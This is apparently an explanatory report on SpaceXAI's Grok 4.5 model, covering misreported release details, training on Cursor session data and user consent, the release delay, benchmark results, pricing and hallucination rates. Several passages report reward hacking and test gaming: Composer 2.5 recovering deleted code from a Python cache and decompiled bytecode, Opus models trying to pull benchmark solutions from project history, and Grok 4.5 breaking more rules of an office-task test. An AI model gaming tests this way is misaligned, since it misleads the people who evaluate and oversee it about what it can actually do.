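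Some coverage also wrongly reported that Grok 4.4 had been released. AskFuzz, a website that covered Grok 4.5's private beta, said Grok 4.4 had shipped in late May with 1 trillion parameters, and Noqta's *xAI's Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta at SpaceX and Tesla* (2026) described the new model as a 50 percent jump over Grok 4.4. But in July, Artificial Analysis, which tests Grok models as they come out, described Grok 4.5 as three times larger than its predecessor. That fits Grok 4.3, which has 0.5 trillion parameters, and rules out a 1-trillion-parameter model in between.

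The mistake probably came from reading Musk's roadmap as a record of what had happened. BASENOR's *Grok Gets Major Upgrades*, a round-up from May, still described Grok 4.4 as a plan, "targeting 1 trillion". The wrong month probably came from MindStudio's article, which repeated the wait of "two to three weeks" on 1 May as though it were just beginning and so moved the date to late May. ITPUB's article had counted from Musk's April post and put Grok 4.4 in early May. In August MindStudio added a note telling readers to treat its article as the company's plan at the time, not as a status report.

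Tech Times also got the date of the announcement wrong. Its 9 June article dates Musk's post to 5 June and links to a BASENOR round-up of five Grok updates. OraCore's writer worked from the same round-up and described its contents as the updates of 5 June. The wrong date evidently came from that round-up, although BASENOR's earlier article has the correct one. The error made the forecast of a mid-June release look better than it was, because readers would not have known that 11 days of Musk's two-to-three-week window had already passed by 5 June.

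The next day, Tech Times' *Grok V9 Rolls Into Tesla Cars and X* (2026) made a larger mistake by reporting that xAI had begun pushing V9-Medium to Tesla's cars and to X. It also explained why this should worry competitors. The link for the claim leads to Tesla's general support page for Grok. An older Grok was available in Teslas, and Tesla was extending it to more countries, but neither fact is evidence of a new model.

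The two articles have the same author, Jerry Owens, and together they suggest how the error arose. On 9 June Owens wrote that a more capable Grok "flowing into both" the cars and the social network was the kind of integration that worried competitors. On 10 June nearly the same phrase appeared as a description of something already happening. (The second article still advised readers to watch the pace of the rollout and not assume it.)

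Later reports contradict the Tech Times story. On 29 June, nearly three weeks after Tech Times reported that Grok 4.5 was in customers' cars, Free Press Journal carried a news agency report that the model had entered private beta at SpaceX and Tesla, meaning the companies were testing it internally. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported the launch on 8 July as a new release, and noted that SpaceXAI was pitching the model more for coding and agentic work than as a consumer chatbot.

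## Training with Cursor and the delay to July

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with help from Cursor, which contributed records of programmers at work and experience with reinforcement learning. Both were relevant to Grok's weakness on long coding tasks. Cursor was still an independent company at the time, and its users had agreed to its terms, not SpaceX's.

### From option to acquisition

SpaceX and Cursor announced on 21 April 2026 that they would train models together. According to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026), SpaceX could either buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration. Fortune (2026) reported that investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025. By April, Cursor was discussing new funding at a valuation above $50 billion.

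Cursor wrote at the time that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". SpaceX had the chips, but it lacked a coding model that its own engineers wanted to use and had few business customers for one. Fortune reports that 67 percent of the Fortune 500 used Cursor's tools. *Cursor Staff Meet With xAI Employees as Layoffs, Exits Mount* (Wayt, Bratton and Woo) reports that Cursor employees were visiting xAI's offices within weeks of the deal.

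SpaceX went public on 12 June, according to the Catalan newspaper Ara. It exercised its option to buy Cursor two trading days later, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026). WTOP (2026) reported that the purchase should close in the third quarter, and Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026) gives the closing date as 14 August. When Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, Cursor was still what The Information called a "soon-to-be subsidiary", although Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) already described it as a unit of SpaceXAI.

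SpaceX paid in shares, and the number depended on their average price over the seven trading days before the closing. In June, Fortune calculated that $60 billion would buy about 312 million shares. Cursor's shareholders received 389 million at the closing, according to SpaceX's filing, as cited in onyxdigital's blog post *Four months before the deal closed, the data was already moving*. The share price had fallen by about a fifth in the meantime, so SpaceX had to issue about a quarter more shares, which further diluted its existing shareholders.

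### What Cursor had learned from Composer 2.5

Cursor released its own coding model, Composer 2.5, in May. The DeepLearning.AI article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters (32 billion active) from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained it further on code, then ran reinforcement learning in a simulated copy of its own harness, so the model trained with the same tools it would later have in the product.

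Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a problem with training on long attempts. An attempt can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, but the reward is a single score at the end. If one of the model's 300 tool calls is to a tool that doesn't exist, the model may get an error, carry on and still solve the task. The score then hardly reflects the mistake, so training does little to discourage it.

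Cursor's remedy was to give feedback at the point of the mistake. The software inserts a short hint there, such as a list of the available tools, and computes the model's next-token probabilities again. With the hint, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability. Training then moves the probabilities the model produces without the hint towards those it produces with it, for that step only. The gap between the two is a standard quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In one common form it is

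$$D = \sum_t p(t \mid c)\,\log\frac{p(t \mid c)}{p(t \mid c, h)},$$

where $t$ runs over the possible next tokens, $c$ is the text so far and $h$ is the hint. $D$ is zero when the hint makes no difference, which means the model has absorbed the lesson.

Composer 2.5 also trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one type, an agent takes a working codebase with a large set of tests and deletes a feature without breaking the rest. The model then has to rebuild the feature so that it passes its tests. Cursor found that the model sometimes earned the reward without doing the intended work, which developers call reward hacking. In one case it reconstructed a deleted function's signature from a leftover Python cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to recover the interface of a third-party library.

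Cursor's launch post for Grok 4.5 describes a similar approach to building tasks but does not mention the hints. The general method evidently carried over, though perhaps not every technique. The post on Composer 2.5 also mentions "a significantly larger model" that Cursor and SpaceXAI were training from scratch with ten times the total computation. That model may not have been V9-Medium, which got its Cursor data only after its main run and was less than 50% larger than Composer 2.5, so the tenfold figure may not apply to Grok 4.5.

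### What a coding record contains

Cursor says Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which capture how users interact with codebases and software tools. A hypothetical session shows why such data is useful. A developer asks an AI agent to fix a bug that makes an online shop apply discount codes twice.

1. The agent searches the codebase for "discount" and finds two lines that apply it.
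2. It deletes one and runs the tests. Three tests for refunds fail.
3. It opens the refund code and sees that refunds depend on the deleted line.
4. It restores the line and adds a check for whether a discount has already been applied. The tests pass.
5. The developer accepts the check but rejects another edit, in which the agent renamed a variable for no good reason.

The finished code differs from the original by one small check and shows none of the work that led to it. The record also contains the search, the failed tests, the diagnosis and the rejected edit. A language model learns by predicting what comes next, so a model that trains on the record has to predict what a competent programmer does after three tests fail, something it gets almost no practice at from finished code.

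Such records have drawbacks too. Unless developers select them carefully, a model will learn the hasty deletion in step 2 along with the repair in step 4. Agents also reread the same files many times in a session, so a trillion tokens of records probably contain less new information than a trillion tokens of separate texts. Neither company has published how it filtered the sessions. A snapshot of Cursor's own codebase got through by accident and compromised Cursor's in-house benchmark.

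Cursor kept the overall mix broader than for Composer 2.5, which it had trained specifically for coding. It added science and mathematics problems, research papers and other office work.

### Adding the data late

Musk wrote in a 25 May post that the Cursor data was part of "supplementary training", with more to come. On 28 June he said this was "not quite as good" as having the data from the start.

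SpaceXAI would have had to restart training to include the Cursor data from the beginning. Its model card gives January 2026 as the cutoff for pretraining data, three months before the Cursor deal, and the main run was probably over by about 18 May.

Developers usually make larger adjustments to a model's parameters early in training and smaller ones towards the end. Early data therefore helps form the internal patterns on which the model builds everything else, while late data mostly adapts patterns formed from other text. Making larger adjustments late can damage what the model has already learned. But little comes after late data to dilute its effect, so developers often save their best data for the end. Musk's "not quite as good" seems about right, though he also had an incentive to say it because he had newer models to promote.

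AI CERTs' May article put the Cursor stage at roughly a week, which is feasible even for trillions of tokens. By the $6ND$ rule, training on 2 trillion tokens takes about $5.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations if V9-Medium has 46 billion active parameters, and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ if it has 420 billion. An H100, an older Nvidia chip, performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, finishing in a week would take about 2,300 H100s in the first case and 21,000 in the second, and SpaceXAI had tens of thousands of faster chips.

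### Reinforcement learning, step by step

For each task, an engineer specified a problem and a way to verify a solution. Large groups of AI agents then built, tested and refined the environment, which included the codebase, data and tools the model would work with. Cursor wrote that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. The testing matters because a faulty check rewards wrong answers, and the model will learn to produce them.

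Cursor designed many of the problems to be so hard that even the leading models failed them. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task several times, and training reinforces the attempts that did better than the rest. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, there is nothing to compare. For a task that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance of this happening in $n$ independent attempts is

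$$p^n + (1-p)^n.$$

With eight attempts, the chance that all of them have the same result is under 1 percent when the model solves the task half the time. It rises to 43 percent at a success rate of 90 percent, and to 92 percent at a success rate of 99 percent. SpaceXAI has not named its method, but a model learns little from a task it always solves, whatever the method. The chance is also 92 percent for a task the model solves only 1 percent of the time, so the problems also had to be ones the model could sometimes solve.

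During training, SpaceXAI used automated graders and other models to score the model's attempts at the tasks. A model can grade work that tests can't, such as a legal memo, but the model in training may learn to get high scores from the grader without doing the work well.

Some attempts ran for hours, and waiting for the slowest one before each update would have left most of the chips idle. SpaceXAI's system updated the model asynchronously, while long attempts were still running. The drawback is that an attempt may start with one version of the model and finish several updates later, which makes it a slightly outdated guide to what the current version would do.

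SpaceXAI says all of the training ran on tens of thousands of GB300 chips. If ITPUB's April figure of 550,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 was right, 20,000 chips would be about 4 percent of the total and 90,000 about 16 percent. SpaceXAI has not published how long the chips ran, so the total computation is hard to estimate.

### Whose data, and with what consent

In a footnote to the model card, SpaceXAI calls the material "anonymized Cursor workflow data". Anonymising data normally means removing names, email addresses and similar details, but the code itself may remain, and it can reveal which company it belongs to. The footnote does not explain how the data was anonymised or what "workflow" covers.

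Cursor promises in its *Terms of Service* not to train AI models on users' content, or let a third party do so, unless the user has explicitly agreed. "Content" covers both what users enter and what the AI returns. *AI Model Training Opt-In*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows that this clause was in force on 30 April, between the SpaceX deal and the supplemental training. Cursor's *Privacy Policy* adds exceptions for content that users report to Cursor or that Cursor flags for a security review.

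Cursor can share usage data more freely, in aggregated or de-identified form. It defines usage data as technical logs and similar records that exclude content. But logs without code or prompts would not help a model much with debugging, and Cursor wrote that Grok 4.5 learned from "developer-agent interactions". The training therefore probably used content and depended on users' consent.

Users give that consent by turning off Privacy Mode. Cursor may then store their code, prompts and editing actions and use them to "train our models", according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Teams have Privacy Mode on by default, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. A forum thread, *Grok-Code-Fast-1 Data Retention/Training Policy (Free Period)*, quotes a Cursor statement that more than half of all users have it on. If Cursor followed its own rules, the data came from a minority of users, probably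 mostly individuals.

Some of them may not have meant to agree. People choose the setting when they create an account, and Martisiute (2026) admits in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* to allowing training by accident.

It is also debatable whether Grok 4.5 is one of "our models". Cursor treats it as one and includes it in its "first-party model pool". But Cursor makes a stricter promise in its entry in Slack's app directory, Slack's *Cursor*. With Privacy Mode off, it may store data to improve its product, "but never for third-party training". In May SpaceXAI was a separate company, and it went on to sell the resulting model itself, so on an ordinary reading this was third-party training. The terms of service would permit that with the user's agreement, but the Slack entry would not. However, the entry is a summary, not the main contract, and it may be out of date.

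Cursor changed its privacy overview on 15 July, a week after the release. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded the edit and rated its severity as low. In the June version, Cursor told users with Privacy Mode off that their prompts and limited telemetry might go to the provider of any model they selected. Accounts created before 15 October 2025 were exempt. Cursor removed both this statement and the exemption, so people with older accounts lost a written assurance. It also added SpaceXAI to the companies whose retention policies users should read. The edit does not show whether Cursor had changed what it shared or only how it described it.

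### The objections and Cursor's reply

In *Warning*, Penn (2026) urged users without an enterprise contract to have their data deleted before the acquisition closed. Penn, who is not a lawyer, argued that xAI trains on users' data by default and, as Cursor's owner, could take over existing records without asking. The advice came too late for Grok 4.5, because a lot of Cursor data was already in the model by 25 May.

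Clayton Bax, who wrote the onyxdigital post, objects to this. Bax found in SpaceX's quarterly report that the company signed a computing agreement with Cursor in April, along with the option, and that the two agreed to work on improving Grok. Bax's complaint is that outsiders can't tell whether the trillions of tokens were public code, prompts, rejected suggestions, companies' proprietary code or a mixture. Bax does not allege that anyone trained on private code, but asked both companies what was in the data, whether it included paying enterprise customers and whether users could opt out. Privacy Mode at least partly answers the question about opting out. The stronger objection is that the make-up of the data is still unknown.

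Cursor's staff did respond to a narrower worry about what happens to people's code when they use Grok 4.5. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported that in July a security researcher found Grok Build, SpaceXAI's own coding agent, uploading far more of customers' code than it needed, and that SpaceXAI promised to delete all the user data uploaded until then. In Cursor's forum thread *Share your Thoughts on Grok 4.5!*, one user ruled Grok out until there was "something concrete" on privacy. Cursor's staff replied that Grok Build is a separate product and that Privacy Mode works for Grok 4.5 as it does for other models. The reply did not address what went into training Grok 4.5. Another user in the thread had turned Privacy Mode off, hoping to make future versions better.

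The records may also include output from other companies' models, because Cursor had long sold access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and many of the agents in its sessions ran on them. Training one model on another's output, known as distillation, can transfer some of the second model's ability to the first. IDC (2026) notes that Musk acknowledged under oath that xAI had trained Grok on OpenAI outputs in violation of OpenAI's terms, but that nobody has accused Cursor of misusing OpenAI's models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 August, announced that OpenAI would stop supplying Cursor and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Neither SpaceXAI nor Cursor has disclosed whether Grok 4.5's data included rival models' output, and removing all of it would have meant removing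 the agent's side of many sessions.

### The training summary for the European Union

The EU-required summary that SpaceXAI updated on 12 August covers both Grok 4.5 and its successor, Grok 4.6. SpaceXAI made Grok 4.6 by training Grok 4.5 further.

| Type of data | Range SpaceXAI ticked |
|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | More than 1 billion |
| Audio | More than 1 million hours |
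| Video | More than 1 million hours |

Each is the highest range on the form. SpaceXAI names public internet data as the main source, including posts on X, scientific and legal texts, and source code. It also lists licensed material, private datasets from third parties, people's conversations with Grok, and synthetic data from its own models, including Grok 4.3. Its web crawler collected pages from January 2024 to June 2026. The end date is later than the January cutoff in the model card, presumably because the summary also covers later training stages and Grok 4.6.

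SpaceXAI's summary mentions the Cursor data only in connection with the extra training for Grok 4.6. A reader of the summary alone could conclude that Grok 4.5 used none, although the model card and Cursor's launch post both say it used Cursor data. The summary's general mention of third-party content may be meant to cover this.

SpaceXAI also ticked "No" when asked whether it had signed the EU code of practice that includes commitments to respect copyright holders' opt-outs. It says it does not train on posts by X users who have opted out, and it says it follows websites' instructions not to use their pages for training.

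### From mid-June to 8 July

The two to three weeks Musk had given for the release ended on 15 June without one. On 28 June he announced that Grok 4.5 was in private beta at SpaceX and Tesla. Free Press Journal quotes him as saying that in early tests it was "close to, perhaps exceeding Opus", Anthropic's model. He also wrote that reinforcement learning was still improving the model and that the Grok Build harness was getting better. In the same announcement he promised a new model "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year.

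SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 ten days later, on 8 July, as Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026) reported. That was 44 days after Musk's post and 23 days after the end of his window.

Neither Musk's announcements nor the launch posts gave a reason for the delay. The most likely reason is that reinforcement learning took longer than he had allowed. On 25 May it was still a few days from starting. If it began on 28 May, his window left 11 to 18 days for reinforcement learning, final testing and release preparations, even though single attempts could run for hours. The actual release date allowed up to 41 days. Musk's comment on 28 June that the model was still improving also suggests that the team saw a benefit in continuing. Cursor's launch post mentions new safeguards for the model's cybersecurity abilities, and these may also have taken time. There is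 no evidence that SpaceX's stock market listing, which fell within the original window, delayed the release.

On 8 July, the model was available in Cursor, in Grok Build and to developers through SpaceXAI's API, but not yet in the European Union, where SpaceXAI expected to offer its products with the model in mid-July. It was also not yet available in Grok's consumer apps or on X. In the model card of 14 July, SpaceXAI promised to add Grok 4.5 there "at a later date".

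## Grok 4.5 on release: the coding claim tested

Cursor offered Grok 4.5 on every subscription plan from 8 July and doubled subscribers' allowance for using it during the first week. Grok 4.5 became the default model in Grok Build. SpaceXAI left the European Union out of the initial release and gave no reason in its launch post. By 14 July, the SpaceXAI model card also listed add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and outside platforms such as OpenRouter and Snowflake.

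SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens (the text a user sends) and $6 per million output tokens for Grok 4.5. Reuters noted that Anthropic charged $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 was cheap compared with its rivals, but it cost more than Grok 4.3, which had been priced at $1.25 and $2.50. SpaceXAI's own customers therefore faced a rise of 60 percent for input and 140 percent for output.

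The model could handle up to 500,000 tokens at a time, half of Grok 4.3's limit. Above 200,000 input tokens, both prices double, to $4 and $12. Osmani warns developers in *Notes on Grok 4.5* to budget for this, because agents working on large codebases often exceed that threshold. Cursor also sold a faster variant at $4 and $18.

### The improvement over V8-small

In May, Musk had promised a model much better than V8-small at hard coding tasks. Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.5 at launch and gave it 54 on its Intelligence Index, 16 points more than Grok 4.3. Only Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher. The gain implies a score of 38 for Grok 4.3, which had scored 53 on version 4.0 of the index. The tests had since become harder, so comparing the published scores of 53 and 54 would understate the improvement.

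The index covers office work, science and factual knowledge as well as coding, so it is only indirect evidence for Musk's claim. Artificial Analysis also has a Coding Agent Index, which combines three coding benchmarks, and for this it runs each model in its developer's own harness. Grok 4.5 in Grok Build scored 76, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex and one point behind Fable 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. But the launch results include no score for Grok 4.3 on that index.

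The model card appears to compare Grok 4.5 directly with Grok 4.3, listing them at 53 and 44 percent respectively on the coding benchmark DeepSWE 1.1. The 44 percent figure is probably mislabelled. SpaceXAI's launch post gives that score to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, and so does the benchmark's own leaderboard of 20 June, DeepSWE (2026), which does not list Grok 4.3.

Two other comparisons are more useful. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, Grok 4.20 scored 44.7 percent in the spring and Grok 4.5 later scored 55 percent, though Artificial Analysis may have adjusted the test in the meantime. An earlier coding model, grok-build-0.1, solved 13 percent of the tasks on version 1.0 of DeepSWE, according to a copy of the leaderboard. Grok 4.5 solved 53 percent on version 1.1 in the same harness. It is unclear whether grok-build-0.1 was built on V8-small, and the benchmark changed between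 versions. However, none of the six other models on both leaderboards moved by more than nine points, so most of the 40-point difference must come from the models.

Musk was therefore right that the model was a major improvement, but there is less evidence of improvement in coding than one would expect from a company that had made coding the selling point.

### Which Opus?

Musk made a bolder claim at launch, calling Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost". Opus is a line of models, and in the weeks after launch testers compared Grok 4.5 with four of them, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8. *Model Drop*, an issue of an AI newsletter (handyai, 2026), reports that SpaceXAI internally judged Grok 4.5 to roughly match Opus 4.7.

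Opus was also no longer the best model Anthropic sold, since Fable 5 had come out in June. The "Opus-class" label therefore meant that Grok 4.5 was claimed to match the tier below the top. Axios reported that SpaceXAI did not claim to beat its competitors' largest and latest models.

Against Opus 4.7 the launch charts support it easily. Grok 4.5 leads on all four benchmarks that include the older model, by margins from 0.4 points on SWE-Bench Pro to 22 points on DeepSWE 1.0. Opus 4.8 is a harder comparison, and the model card has scores for both models on nine tests of coding ability. (A tenth test in the card's coding chapter measures honesty.)

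| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Grok 4.5 | Opus 4.8 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE 1.0 | Make substantial changes to real codebases | 62.0% | 55.8% | Artificial Analysis, in makers' own harnesses |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | The same kind of work, with stricter grading | 53.0% | 59.8% | Datacurve, in a common harness |
| ApexSWE | Connect several services; diagnose failures | 51.2% | 47.3% | Not stated |
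| SWE-Bench Pro | Fix hard issues that span several files | 64.7% | 69.2% | Each developer, for its own model |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | Fix issues in several programming languages | 78.0% | 84.4% | Cursor |
| SWE-Marathon | Finish projects that take hours | 29.0% | 26.0% | Not stated |
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a program without its source code | 57.2% | 57.1% | Not stated |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do difficult tasks by typing commands | 83.3% | 78.9% | Each developer, for its own model |
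| SWE-Atlas-QnA | Answer questions about a codebase | 84.0% | 82.0% | Artificial Analysis |

Grok 4.5 is clearly ahead on five tests and behind on three, and ProgramBench is a tie. The average of the nine differences is 0.2 points in Grok's favour, which is as close to level as anyone could ask. (The ProgramBench figures are shares of tests passed. Almost no model rebuilds a whole program correctly.)

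Grok's three losses were on DeepSWE 1.1, which used one harness for every model, and the two SWE-Bench tests, which SpaceXAI measured with "a fixed agent scaffold" (another term for a harness), according to the card. Two of its wins, on DeepSWE 1.0 and Terminal-Bench, came in Grok Build. That pattern would fit a model that depends heavily on its own harness, but it isn't proof, because Opus 4.8's score on SWE-Bench Pro is Anthropic's own figure and Anthropic may have used a different setup.

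There are also reasons to discount SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6 percent on it, behind GLM 5.2 at 62.1, but leads GLM 5.2 by 23 points on DeepSWE 1.1. The two benchmarks can't both be good guides to the same ability. Shi (2026), an engineer at Datacurve, the company behind the rival benchmark, gives a possible explanation in the talk *DeepSWE*. SWE-Bench Pro takes many of its tasks from public code changes, so a model may have seen the solution in training or may find it in the project's stored history during the test. Shi's team found that Opus 4.6 tried to recover the solution from the history in 25 percent of runs and Opus 4.7 in 18 percent, and saw no attempts by GPT models. Shi doesn't report how often the attempts succeeded or give a figure for Opus 4.8. SpaceXAI says it controlled for such cheating in its own run.

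### The DeepSWE reversal

DeepSWE has produced opposite results for the same two models. Datacurve had engineers write its 113 tasks from scratch, based on 91 open-source projects, instead of copying past changes. One task is to add support for configuration files to a library for building command-line tools. The instructions are short, about 2,200 characters on average, but the reference solutions average 668 lines of code. Hand-written tests check what the finished program does, not how the model organised the code. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the leaderboard, each model attempts the full set four times, and its score is the share of attempts that pass.

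Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.8 by 6.2 points on version 1.0 but lost by 6.8 on version 1.1. (The leaderboard and SpaceXAI's launch post put Opus 4.8 at 59 percent on version 1.1, not 59.8, which would make the gap six points.) Outsiders produced both of Grok's scores. Artificial Analysis ran version 1.0 in Grok Build, and Datacurve ran version 1.1 in mini-swe-agent, a deliberately simple harness that works with any model. The newsletter handyai is therefore partly wrong to present Grok's fall from 62 to 53 as the difference between the maker's setup and everyone else's.

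The benchmark had changed too. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, version 1.1 requires the agent to commit its work, meaning save it to the project's history. The grader then copies those commits into a clean environment and tests them. An agent that wrote correct code but failed to commit it would presumably get no credit. Shi adds that the new version removes all later history from the project, to stop models from finding solutions there.

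Older leaderboards help separate the effects of the two changes, because Datacurve had already run several models on version 1.0 in the common harness. A second copy of the DeepSWE leaderboard has the figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

| Model | Version 1.0, maker's harness | Version 1.0, common harness | Version 1.1, common harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 64.3% | 70% | 67% |
| Opus 4.8 | 55.8% | 58% | 59% |
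| Opus 4.7 | 40.1% | 54% | – |
| Grok 4.5 | 62.0% | – | 53% |

Moving from the maker's harness to the common one raised all three rivals' scores, by between 2 and 14 points. The new version then made little difference to the stronger models. Opus 4.8 gained one point, GPT-5.5 lost three and GPT-5.4 lost four. If the new version affected Grok 4.5 similarly, it would have scored between 52 and 57 percent on version 1.0 in the common harness. Switching from Grok Build to the common harness would then have lowered its score by five to ten points, whereas the same kind of switch raised its rivals' scores.

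That is an estimate of a score nobody seems to have published, and it could be off. The new version doesn't affect every model alike, since Gemini 3.5 Flash rose nine points between versions. Artificial Analysis and Datacurve may also have set different time limits or handled crashes differently.

Another problem is that both gaps are small. Six or seven points on a set of 113 tasks is about seven or eight tasks. For success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference, treating the two models' results as independent, is at most

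$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38+0.558\times0.442}{113}} \approx 0.065,$$

or 6.5 points. The real figure is lower, since both models attempt the same tasks and tend to fail on the same ones. Still, a different set of 113 tasks could plausibly have put either model ahead. The margins on the leaderboard, such as plus or minus two points for Opus 4.8, cover only the variation between runs on the same tasks.

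The reversal suggests that Grok 4.5 and Grok Build work unusually well together, but it can't show that either model is better at programming. This fit probably comes from reinforcement learning in a similar harness, as Cursor had done with Composer 2.5, although neither company has said which harness it used for Grok 4.5. The 62 percent result is more relevant to a programmer who uses Grok Build, and the 53 percent result to a company that wants to put the model in its own software. Neither result covers Cursor, which has its own harness. Shi's team found that the common harness gives results similar to those from makers' harnesses, but checked this on only ten tasks, all from SWE-Bench Pro.

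The choice also matters for the Coding Agent Index, which combines DeepSWE with versions of Terminal-Bench and SWE-Atlas-QnA. With DeepSWE 1.0, a plain average of the model card's three figures is 76.4 for Grok 4.5, close to the published 76, and 72.2 for Opus 4.8. With DeepSWE 1.1, the average is 73.4 for Grok and 73.6 for Opus. Grok's lead over Opus 4.8 in agentic coding therefore depends on makers' own harnesses.

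### Beyond coding

Musk's phrase covered more than coding, and SpaceXAI also sold the model for office work. On GDPval-AA, the Elo-rated test of professional tasks, Grok 4.5 scored 1,543 and Opus 4.8 scored 1,600, which means a judge would prefer Grok's work about 42 percent of the time. The model card lists Grok 4.3 at 1,085 on the same scale, so Grok 4.5 should beat it about 93 percent of the time. On a simulation of a bank's customer service, Grok 4.5 scored 33 percent, the highest result Artificial Analysis had recorded, against 28 percent for Opus 4.8. It also led on AutomationBench-AA, which covers work across 40 simulated office applications, by 51.4 to 48.5 percent, though handyai notes that it broke more of the test's rules.

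Opus 4.8 scores 40.7 percent on RelBench, a test of forecasting from linked database tables, and Grok 4.5 scores 38.4 percent. The two are half a point apart on questions that require several web searches, and Opus 4.8 leads by two points on the Intelligence Index as a whole. These results make "Opus-class" a fair description of Grok 4.5, if a slightly generous one outside its own harness.

### The CursorBench leak

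The launch charts left out CursorBench, Cursor's own benchmark, because the training data included a snapshot of Cursor's codebase that gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the test. In a footnote to its launch post, Cursor wrote that "the exact impact is unclear" and said it had removed the data for future models and was working on a larger update to CursorBench.

A model can benefit from such a leak without memorising any answers. If its training data showed where a project keeps its payment code and what the functions are called, it can skip much of the exploration that the benchmark is supposed to test. The newsletter handyai claims that the answers were memorised, but Cursor's footnote doesn't support that. Leaving the score out was right, and Cursor deserves some credit for admitting the leak, since outsiders could hardly have discovered it.

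The leak calls for some caution about the other scores too. Cursor could recognise its own code more easily than fragments of public benchmarks in trillions of tokens of other people's sessions. Some of those sessions may well have come from developers running the benchmarks, though there is no evidence that this happened. DeepSWE's original tasks offer some protection, but Datacurve distributes the reference solutions with them, so this protection is weaker for any model trained on data collected after the benchmark came out.

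### Cost per task

Artificial Analysis recorded each model's cost on the Coding Agent Index. The table's last column divides the cost of a task by the number of tokens it used. The list prices for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT 5.5* (2026).

| Model and harness | List price, input / output | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per million tokens used |
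|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, Grok Build | $2 / $6 | 1.9 million | $2.49 | $1.31 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | $5 / $30 | 6.2 million | $5.07 | $0.82 |
| Fable 5, Claude Code | $10 / $50 | 7.2 million | $11.80 | $1.64 |

(Artificial Analysis also gives $2.59 for Grok 4.5 in the same article, without explaining the difference.)

Artificial Analysis attributes the low cost to both low prices and low token use, but the last column shows that low token use accounts for nearly all of it. Grok 4.5 cost half as much per task as GPT-5.5 even though its average token was 60 percent more expensive. Fable 5 cost 4.7 times as much per task as Grok 4.5 because it used 3.8 times as many tokens and its average token cost 1.25 times as much.

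The list prices are misleading for agents because the harness resends the whole session at each step, so most of the tokens are ones the model has already processed. Companies cache these tokens and charge less for them. SpaceXAI charged $0.50 per million cached tokens, a quarter of its normal input price, while competitors charged between 1 and 10 percent of theirs, according to handyai. For GPT-5.5 that means at most $0.50, so Grok 4.5 had no price advantage over it on most of an agent's tokens.

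Resending the session also explains how token use can differ so much. If each step adds $k$ tokens, a session of $n$ steps sends

$$k + 2k + \dots + nk = \frac{k\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps use about 5 million tokens and 50 steps use about 1.3 million. An agent that needs half as many steps therefore uses roughly a quarter of the tokens. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.5 solves tasks in less than half the steps of comparable models, which fits the measured ratios of 3.3 and 3.8 fairly well.

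Grok 4.5 also writes less than Opus 4.8. By SpaceXAI's count, it produced 15,954 output tokens per task on SWE-Bench Pro, while Opus 4.8 produced 67,020. At list prices, that output costs about $0.10 for Grok 4.5 and $1.68 for Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 is cheaper on the general Intelligence Index too. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) puts the average cost per task at $0.31 for Grok 4.5, $0.99 for GPT-5.5, $1.80 for Opus 4.8 and $2.75 for Fable 5.

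The Decoder suggested in its headline that benchmark gaps may not matter much at prices this low. That depends on what a solved task is worth. Fable 5 costs $9.31 more per coding task than Grok 4.5, or $931 more per hundred tasks. In makers' harnesses, it solves about four more DeepSWE tasks per hundred, so each extra success costs about $227. In the common harness, it solves 17 more, so each costs about $55 if the difference in cost stays the same. A company that pays programmers to repair failed attempts could easily find an extra success worth $55 but not $227.

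### More answers, right and wrong

The least flattering number in the launch results was the hallucination rate, which rose from 25 percent for Grok 4.3 to 54 percent for Grok 4.5. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics. The hallucination rate excludes questions a model answered correctly. It is the share of the remaining questions that the model got wrong instead of declining to answer, so the 54 percent figure does not mean that 54 percent of Grok 4.5's answers were wrong.

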